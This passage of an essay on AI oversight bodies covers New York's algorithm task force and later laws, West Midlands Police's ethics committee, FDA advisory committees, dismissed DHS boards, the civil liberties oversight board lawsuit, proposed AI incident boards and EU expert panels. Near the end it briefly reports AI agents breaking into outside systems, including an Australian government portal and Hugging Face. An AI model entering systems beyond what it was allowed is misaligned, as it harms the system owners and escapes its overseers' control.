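On the day the official report came out, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismisses the post as an attempt by the mayor to look active. Some members of the task force praised it as a first step. The post followed the task force's advice to centralise the work, but an officer whose post was created by mayoral order has little protection from the mayor.

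A week later Peter Koo, who had chaired the April hearing, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. This would restore much of what the council had dropped in 2017. The civic technology group BetaNYC urged the council to use the shadow report's definition of an automated decision system, so lawmakers at least knew about the report. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022. Koo had questioned the chairs at length about the missing list, and the members' testimony probably helped persuade him that the law should require one.

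In November 2020, Stoyanovich returned to the technology committee to testify on a bill about software for screening job applicants (Stoyanovich (2020), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*). The police came under a separate law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, which the council passed in 2020 and strengthened in April 2025, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025). Díaz had asked the task force to support a law of this kind, but campaigners were fighting for the act before the task force existed.

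On 25 November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own algorithms. One bill would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools before agencies use them and to investigate complaints. Another would require the office to set minimum standards for agencies. The third would require it to publish a list of the systems it had assessed, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). The list would omit any system the office had not yet assessed, although agencies would still have to report under Local Law 35.

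The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) listed the bill for the new office as awaiting the mayor's decision. A city bill can become law without the mayor's signature if the mayor does not veto it within 30 days, as happened with Local Law 49. A separate local law of 2026 required a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees (New York City Council).

The task force had recommended a central office with guidelines and a channel for public questions, and the shadow report had called for a permanent, independent body that could enforce the rules. The office proposed six years later in the GUARD Act combines parts of both. But the Act's sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, justified it by saying that agencies had been left "to guess their way through AI", and the council's announcement did not credit either report (New York City Council (2025)). By 2025 many people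 were proposing similar offices. The task force and its critics probably helped to keep the idea under discussion in New York, but there is no direct evidence that they shaped the bills.

### Proposals before use in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police serves Birmingham and the surrounding area. In 2019 the force and the region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who holds the force to account, set up an ethics committee for the force's data projects and recruited outside experts to it. The force's data scientists bring a project to the committee as a proposal and return before officers start using the finished tool. Members can advise the force to go ahead, make changes, provide more information or drop the project, but the chief constable makes the final decision. The commissioner's office publishes the papers and minutes, so outsiders can compare the force's proposals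 with the members' comments.

The committee's best-known case concerns a model called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police, built it from records on millions of people. Its developers at first claimed a precision of up to 75%, meaning that up to three in four of the people it flagged would commit such an offence.

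The developers then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. The model's true precision was far lower. Wired UK reported in August 2020 that the developers had told the committee about the error in a briefing that March, and that the committee had unanimously rejected the project in July. The police stopped developing the model in that form and never used it in operations.

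The committee did not find the error, and a model that performed so badly might have failed even without its advice. But the committee made the developers explain the problem to outsiders, and it refused a revised version of the project. Publishing the committee's papers also mattered, because Wired's reporter found the story in them. In New York, by contrast, members needed a council hearing to get a promise of two examples.

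Timing also made the West Midlands committee's advice easier to accept. The force lost some money and pride by dropping Most Serious Violence, but no officer depended on the tool yet. An agency that has used a system for years has staff trained on it and a contract with the supplier, and may face lawsuits if it admits that past decisions were wrong. New York's task force was asking about such systems, so the city's agencies had more reason to resist. Committees that review a tool early may still be ignored, but those that review it after it is in daily use face much more resistance.

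Marion Oswald, a law professor who chaired the committee, argued in a 2022 article about the West Midlands model that ethical review is not enough without clear law, scientific standards and people who are accountable for the results. Oswald knew the committee's work firsthand but was not a neutral judge of it. The argument is still persuasive because an advisory committee cannot overrule a chief constable who disagrees with it.

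Committees that review proposals can also miss uses of AI that nobody proposes. Generative AI has made this weakness more obvious, because an employee with a general-purpose assistant can create a new use in an afternoon. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a false item in the force's intelligence on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, referring to a match against West Ham that had never taken place. The force had used the intelligence in the discussions that led to a ban on the club's fans at a game in Birmingham. Guildford had earlier denied to MPs that AI was involved. If he did not know that someone had relied on Copilot, the committee had little chance of advising against it. Axon's board lost its influence when the company announced a use for the drone that members had never reviewed, but they could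 at least object to the company's decision.

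## Federal boards in the United States

The local committees in New York and the West Midlands gave too little advice to measure how often officials took it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked outside experts hundreds of times to vote on drugs and medical devices, and researchers have compared the votes with the agency's later decisions. Other federal boards provide evidence on how easily a government can remove its experts. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed every member of two boards at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It also dismissed the three Democrats on a third board, which Congress had set up as an independent agency.

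### Votes on drugs

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a drug or medical device in the United States. Before deciding, it can convene an advisory committee of doctors and scientists from outside the agency, along with representatives of patients, the community and industry. Members hear the evidence, sometimes including trial results that would otherwise stay confidential, and usually vote on questions the FDA has written. The agency does not have to follow the vote. The law requires these meetings to be open to the public except in rare cases.

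*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of the meetings concerned the approval of a new product, 78 a new use for an existing one and 27 a safety measure. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time.

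In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than a committee that had voted in favour, mainly because committees vote yes much more often than no. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reported that the agency was more restrictive after 23% of favourable votes. Together, these figures imply that it was more lenient after roughly 20% of unfavourable ones, nearly the same rate.

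The FDA was more likely to depart from the committee's recommendation when the committee was divided. Press coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference. A member might conclude that winning over colleagues before the vote helps, though a split may simply mean that the evidence was close.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered all 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with an FDA decision, the agency followed 262 (88%). For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on how long after the vote it is measured.

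| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed as of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that committees later replaced with new ones. After a year, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. By November 2022 it had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. These approvals typically came about two years after the vote, when the manufacturer may have had better evidence, so Daval and colleagues do not count all of them as overruling the committee. But the FDA seldom asked its advisers to review new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had first rejected. All eight second votes were favourable, and the FDA approved all of the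 drugs.

### Agreement and influence

An 88% agreement rate could mean that the FDA's advisers usually persuade it. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may instead be good at predicting what the agency was already going to do, or that officials may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision they want. Vote counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. In many cases, FDA staff and committee members probably had little to argue about, since they were looking at the same trials.

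The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. The agreement rate covers only cases where the FDA convened a committee, so it can stay high while the advisers lose influence.

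*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review of the research, draws a harsher conclusion from the same figures. It concludes that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and, to protect its reputation, avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. This matches Selznick's description of formal co-optation. The reading is plausible, but the figures do not show anyone's motives. Daval and colleagues also suggest more mundane reasons for the decline, such as the resources needed to prepare for meetings and disruption from the pandemic.

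Cases in which the agency plainly wanted a different outcome are more informative. In 2020 a committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA approved it the following June. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the study with Daval and so had a personal stake in the subject. The resignations did not reverse the approval, but the public vote had given other institutions a reason to doubt it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely restricted its coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024. OpenAI's well-being council was just as united against adult mode, but outsiders learned of its objection only through a leak.

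### Advice on generative AI devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. Many of these depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company has trained and may keep changing. Members wanted manufacturers to report how often a device hallucinates, how it can fail and how well it works for different groups of patients, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). They also wanted a plan for monitoring the device after sale, especially when the manufacturer could learn little about the foundation model.

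The committee was answering open questions, and the summary records no votes. Most of it describes what members "generally agreed", although Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that members and other participants disagreed at times. Nobody can calculate an agreement rate for advice like this, and the FDA can follow part of it without having to say which part it rejected. Federal conflict-of-interest law applied to all members, according to the minutes of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024). Company advisers often lack this protection. Outsiders could also address members directly at the open hearing, where Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked for rules stricter than the existing ones.

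On 6 November 2025, the FDA's committee met again to discuss AI therapists. The agency asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression, then loosened the conditions step by step. The chatbot became available without a prescription, then diagnosed depression itself, then treated several conditions, and finally was for children.

Members saw a benefit for people who cannot get a therapist, particularly in rural areas. They were more comfortable with a chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists demanding conditions for its use. A doctor should assess the patient before prescribing the chatbot and agree a plan in case the symptoms get worse. The product should make clear that it is not a human therapist. Independent investigators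 should run high-quality trials over a substantial period before the chatbot is used without a doctor. Members also worried about unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, as OpenAI's advisers did two months later.

But the FDA had narrowed the subject. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That set aside products like ChatGPT, which were the subject of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The FDA had a legal reason for this limit, because it regulates medical devices. As a result, members gave careful advice about a hypothetical AI therapist. Millions of people were already confiding in chatbots that no committee had reviewed.

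In January 2026 the FDA updated two guidance documents to make it easier to bring low-risk AI products to market, as HBW Insight's *Makary Touts ‘AI Revolution,’ Announces Guidance Docs On Wellness Products* reported. It responded more fully to the questions it had put to the committee on 18 August, when it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. The paper sets no policy, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it as a framework for dialogue. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, health care providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds of comments.

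Some of the committee's concerns reappear in the paper. Members had wanted a common scale for how independently a device acts, and the FDA is now considering a system that grades devices by their autonomy and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The paper also discusses monitoring both the underlying foundation model and the manufacturer's own model. The agency may be moving away from its advisers on the evidence needed before sale. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at first and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Members had asked for monitoring too, but for AI therapists they wanted it in addition to rigorous trials.

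Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's discussion paper, which followed the two meetings, as part of a longer series of FDA documents on AI. The agency was still asking questions 21 months after the first meeting. The committee probably helped shape the paper, but members had heard the idea of an autonomy scale from an outside speaker, who compared AI therapists with self-driving cars, and FDA staff could have heard it elsewhere.

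### Two boards at Homeland Security

The FDA can decline to convene a committee, but it has used these panels for decades and its staff know how to work with them. The two DHS boards were new, and neither had its own law to protect it.

The department announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The board was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and transport. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. A few came from civil rights and public-interest groups, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

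On 14 November 2024 DHS published a framework it had developed with the board, and several passages match what the civil rights members had long campaigned for. DHS asked AI developers to test their models for bias, protect privacy and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. It asked operators of essential services to be open with the public about how they used AI. The framework also gave civil society groups a role in setting standards and deciding which values and safeguards should guide these systems.

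All of this was voluntary, so a chief executive could endorse independent assessment without committing the company to one. That helps explain how a board with so many chief executives could agree. It is also hard to credit the civil rights members with particular passages, because the board published no record of who proposed what, and Biden's order had already made civil rights one of its aims. But they got their concerns into an official text that the heads of the largest AI companies had helped to write. Trump had won the election nine days before the text was published, and nobody found out whether it would have been useful later as a set of promises to quote back at the companies.

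The Cyber Safety Review Board's work was closer to an investigation. Biden created the board by executive order to review major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. It was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Its members were senior officials and experts from private companies.

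In April 2024 the board published a report on Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had broken into the company's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. Members concluded that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion, and called its security culture inadequate. They also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, then admitted to the board in November 2023 that it was inaccurate. The company did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after members had repeatedly asked when it would.

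The board had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on interviews and on documents that companies and agencies chose to provide. Microsoft cooperated in this case, and had good reason to, because the government was a major customer and the victims included a member of the cabinet. A company with less at stake could have refused, and DHS had asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power. The board's choice of subjects was also open to criticism, because it never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered many federal agencies, although Biden's order had told it to begin there.

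The board's industry members often worked for competitors or suppliers of the companies under review, so the board had members withdraw from particular cases. Heather Adkins of Google, normally the deputy chair, took no part in the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who led a think tank, filled the post instead. This was a sensible precaution, because Microsoft could otherwise have dismissed the findings as a rival's opinion. But recusal also deprives the board of expertise it needs, since the people who best understand a large cloud service tend to work for another one.

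Microsoft accepted the findings. It had begun a security programme in November 2023, before the report, but expanded it afterwards and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board therefore deserves some of the credit for these changes and most of the credit for the corrected explanation.

### The dismissals of January 2025

In the first week of Trump's second term, DHS dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, including these two boards (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The acting secretary said the department wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first in its activities. The dismissal order contained no criticism of either board's work.

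The national security argument was weak for the Cyber Safety Review Board, because the dismissals ended its ongoing inquiry into how Chinese hackers had entered the networks of American telephone companies. There was a clearer political reason for dismissing the AI board. Trump considered Biden's order on AI, the basis for the board's existence, an obstacle to innovation and had just revoked it.

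Neither board's members had much legal ground for resisting. The cyber board rested on an executive order, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025) noted, and a president can change such an order without Congress. Most of the companies on the AI board could still reach the White House, and some signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, but the civil rights groups had no comparable access.

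In May 2025, four senators asked DHS to re-establish the cyber board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025)). In September, Greene said the board was "at a fork in the road" and argued that the administration could improve on the original. By early December 2026, neither DHS board was known to have returned.

### A board created by Congress

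The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have been much harder to dismantle. Congress created it to oversee the government's counterterrorism programmes, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended, and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party.

The board's remit includes AI that intelligence agencies use against terrorism. In 2024, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommended the board as a model for overseeing all AI in national security, citing its independence and access to information, among other features. Members can read classified documents, question officials, and report a refusal to the head of the agency. They can also ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. New York's task force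 had none of these powers, and OpenAI's safety committee has them only over its own company.

The article described the board's weaknesses. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and every member except the chair worked part-time. Since its creation it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. Vacancies had often left it without a quorum, so a president who wanted to limit the board's work had never needed to dismiss members.

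On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, members of the civil liberties oversight board, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and lost their posts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her post, which left the board with one Republican member and no quorum. The White House did not accuse any of them of misconduct. In Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), it said the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his executive authority.

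LeBlanc and Felten sued. The board's governing law sets the length of members' terms but does not expressly forbid the president from ending them early, so the case depends on whether the board's design implicitly protects members from early removal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that it does and ordered their reinstatement. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

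In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order while it considered the case. The court reasoned that only explicit wording can protect officials of this rank from dismissal and that the statute has none, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The Justice Department made the same argument in August. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

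The appeal resumed in November 2026. The members' lawyer told the judges that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted the clause in the original 2004 law that said members served at the pleasure of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). This is a strong argument, because Congress would have had little reason to delete the clause if it wanted the president to keep the power to remove members at will. The government can answer that Congress knew how to write a protection against removal and did not. No ruling had been reported by early December, so LeBlanc and Felten remained off the board.

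Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the law allowed him to stay for at most another year while waiting for a successor. That year ran out while the appeal was on hold, so he could no longer return to the board even if he won. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028.

The board still publishes reports. In April 2026 its staff released one on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and search them for information about Americans. Congress had to decide that month whether to renew it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a favourable account, says the findings make a strong case for renewal because the FBI's searches about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5% complied with the newest rules.

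The public would otherwise lack these facts, so a board without a quorum still has some value. But the staff could not provide a recorded disagreement among members. In the board's 2023 report on the same law, the three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches about Americans and the two Republicans dissented, so Congress could read both arguments. Compliance may well have improved enough by 2026 to change some minds, but the members most likely to question the new figures were no longer on the board.

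### Proposals for an incident board

After AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems in 2026, members of Congress proposed new bodies to investigate. In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would have five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and could subpoena witnesses. It would also have its own engineers and forensic experts, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

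Markey complained that the companies control both the investigation and what the public hears about it. In a recent example given by Johnson, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government statistics portal in June, and the company found out in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI notified his government only on 10 September, by emailing a general inbox.

Two months later, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Their bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, came amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*), though the homeland security secretary blamed those on ageing computers. Members would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish their criteria for choosing incidents (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans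 Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Published criteria would at least make it harder for the board to skip an awkward case such as SolarWinds without explanation.

Neither board could punish anyone or assign legal blame. This can help an investigation, because engineers speak more freely when the findings will not determine who pays damages. Markey's board would also collect anonymous, voluntary reports of near misses and would have to publish its findings (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). Anonymous reporting could have been useful at OpenAI, where staff noticed warning signs for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The board might not have been able to investigate the attack itself, since it would focus mainly on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and a company that hosts AI models may count as neither.

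The bills differ on independence. The House version would place the board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, which dismissed all its advisers in a single day. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the House bill would set rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information. Markey's board would be more independent of the agencies it might criticise, but Senate confirmation and a fixed term did not protect LeBlanc from dismissal. Press accounts of the two bills mention no limit on the president's power to dismiss members. If the appeals court follows its July 2025 reasoning, Congress would have to include an explicit limit. Even that might not protect members, because the Federal Trade Commission's statute had such a limit when Trump dismissed its commissioners.

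Neither bill was known to have passed by early December 2026. The administration takes advice on AI through other channels, including a White House task force led by Jay Clayton. In May, the press reported that the administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to design reviews of new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a group designed with the companies under review could not be independent, and warned that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The Microsoft report is a partial exception to her second point, because the board that wrote it could not impose any penalty but still got a false public explanation corrected.

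## Expert panels of the European Union and the United Nations

The experts who began advising the European Commission on AI in 2018 could only write non-binding documents. Later, 13 independent experts drafted a code that most of the leading AI companies signed. A panel that the Commission appointed in 2026 can vote to refer a particular model to a regulator that can demand changes and impose fines. The United Nations (UN) also has a panel, which can describe the risks of AI but not prescribe policy.

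### Red lines in the 2019 guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and chose the 52 members. Their job was to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment, and the Commission could ignore both. The largest group of members came from industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, counted only four ethicists among the members, himself included.

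Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalls that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The final guidelines had a milder list of "critical concerns".

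Another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, gave a similar account to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl mainly responsible for removing the phrase. Bonefeld-Dahl, who runs DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment. A section on long-term risks was also removed. In it, Metzinger and others had warned about systems that might become extremely intelligent.

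Metzinger (2019) objected to the guidelines before they came out. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, he called them "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that they no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. The group presented the final text on 8 April, and his article accusing it of "ethics washing" appeared immediately. He argued that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay regulation. But he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though a compromise he was not proud of, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

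Other people involved disagreed about how much the group had achieved. Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced it (DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019)). The mathematician Olle Häggström was not a member but had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not use, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The digital rights group Access Now, a member, was willing to help test the guidelines but urged the Commission to set red lines itself.

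Metzinger and Pachl agree on how the phrase disappeared, and their account is probably right. Metzinger's claim about motive is harder to establish. An industry member who sincerely believed that voluntary guidelines were the wrong place for bans would have argued for the same deletions as one who wanted to delay a law. Knowing members' financial interests might have helped outsiders judge their motives, but the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because they contained personal data, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Conflicts of interest also extended beyond company employees. EUobserver found that the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. Access Now also received some money from the industry.

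### From red lines to Article 5

On 26 June 2019 the same group published bolder policy recommendations. It called for regulation in proportion to risk and a review of existing EU laws, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported. The group also restored some of what the guidelines had lost. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists banned practices.

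| Disputed red line | Recommendations of June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Ban scoring on a mass scale | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, by companies as well as governments |
| Autonomous weapons | Seek an international moratorium on offensive ones | Does not apply to military uses |
| AI that people cannot understand or control | No ban | No ban, but safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models |

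Article 5 also bans practices that were not central to the 2019 dispute, including harmful manipulation, the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, and most software that infers emotions at work or school. Police may use live face recognition in public only in listed circumstances. From 2 December 2026, further bans apply to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

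Only one of the three disputed lines therefore became a ban, and the members can take limited credit for it. The Commission's next major document, a February 2020 white paper, disappointed many of them. Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals or mentioned them in passing. The Commission first proposed the bans in April 2021, after digital rights groups and members of the European Parliament had campaigned for them. Parliament later added to the list.

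The group called for a ban on mass scoring in an official document two years before the Commission proposed one, which presumably made the idea easier to defend. Its call for risk-based rules also matches the structure of the Act, though regulators in other fields already worked that way. Despite concerns about ethics washing, the guidelines did not prevent a binding law. They may have delayed one, but five years is not unusually long for the EU to write and pass a complicated law.

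### The chairs who wrote the code

The AI Act leaves much of the detail about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary. A company can use the code to show it meets its legal duties, but the code does not replace the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. In September 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment.

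The chairs had an advantage over Metzinger because they controlled the text. Industry could object to a sentence but not block it, whereas members of the earlier group effectively had a veto. Companies still had leverage because each could threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have failed.

One provision concerned outside evaluation of the riskiest models. In their first draft, in November 2024, the chairs asked companies to have the AI Office or suitable third parties do enough independent expert testing before release. The wording left plenty of room to argue about what was enough. The chairs made this a firm commitment over the next two drafts. Under the third, in March 2025, a company had to obtain an outside risk assessment before release unless it could show that the model was safe enough to do without one. After release, it had to help outside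 researchers examine the model.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if it can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early enough and still could not find anyone qualified, for example after advertising publicly for 20 working days.

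The requirement survived in a narrower form. The March draft required an outside assessment of the risks, which could include the company's reasoning about them, whereas the final text requires an evaluation of the model. An evaluator could therefore run every required test without having to consider METR's question to Anthropic, which was whether the company's methods would reveal a dangerous model. The second exception depends on the supply of evaluators, which was small in 2025.

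Companies pushed hard against the code while the chairs were drafting it. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta complained that the draft's demands were unworkable, and Kent Walker, who had announced Google's failed ethics council in 2019, called the code a step in the wrong direction. The US government also objected to it. In July, days before the code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Meta then refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed.

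Civil society groups complained about unequal access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that the companies whose models the code would cover had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings, where they could do little more than vote for each other's questions. The chairs needed technical facts that only the developers had, but a developer's claim that a test is impossible is easier to believe in a closed workshop where nobody else has run one.

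Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also objected to the third draft because the chairs had moved several risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, onto a list that companies need only consider. Unlike the change to outside evaluation, this move weakened a safeguard that many of the less favoured participants cared about most.

The chairs said they were trying to balance clear commitments with enough flexibility to keep up with the technology. They wrote in their first draft that they had assumed only a few companies and models would fall under the strictest rules, and that the measures would have to change if there were many. This assumption explains why they were prepared to ask so much of each company. They published every draft, so outsiders can see how each clause changed, but the drafts do not show whose comments led to which change, so nobody can say how much of the narrowing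 was due to the companies.

The code did not settle who counts as an independent and qualified evaluator. On 15 July 2026, a year after the code was published, the AI Office discussed a scoring system with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have the right skills and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the company. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The report on the meeting, published in October, gives only the Office's current views. METR and other evaluators had already published their own conditions.

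Regulators have begun to rely on the provision. In November 2026 the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, and that the AI Office had asked the largest companies how they did so (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Act states this duty less plainly. The Commission seems to have adopted the chairs' wording as its understanding of the law, which is more influence than any member of the 2018 group can show.

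### How members join the scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or three associated countries, with no more than three from any one country.

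Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The qualification about contracts matters because some members come from organisations that test companies' models, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. Such people know the most about how models misbehave but are also the most likely to have dealings with the companies. All members must declare their interests, and the European Commission publishes the declarations along with members' biographies, which is a clear improvement on the 2018 group.

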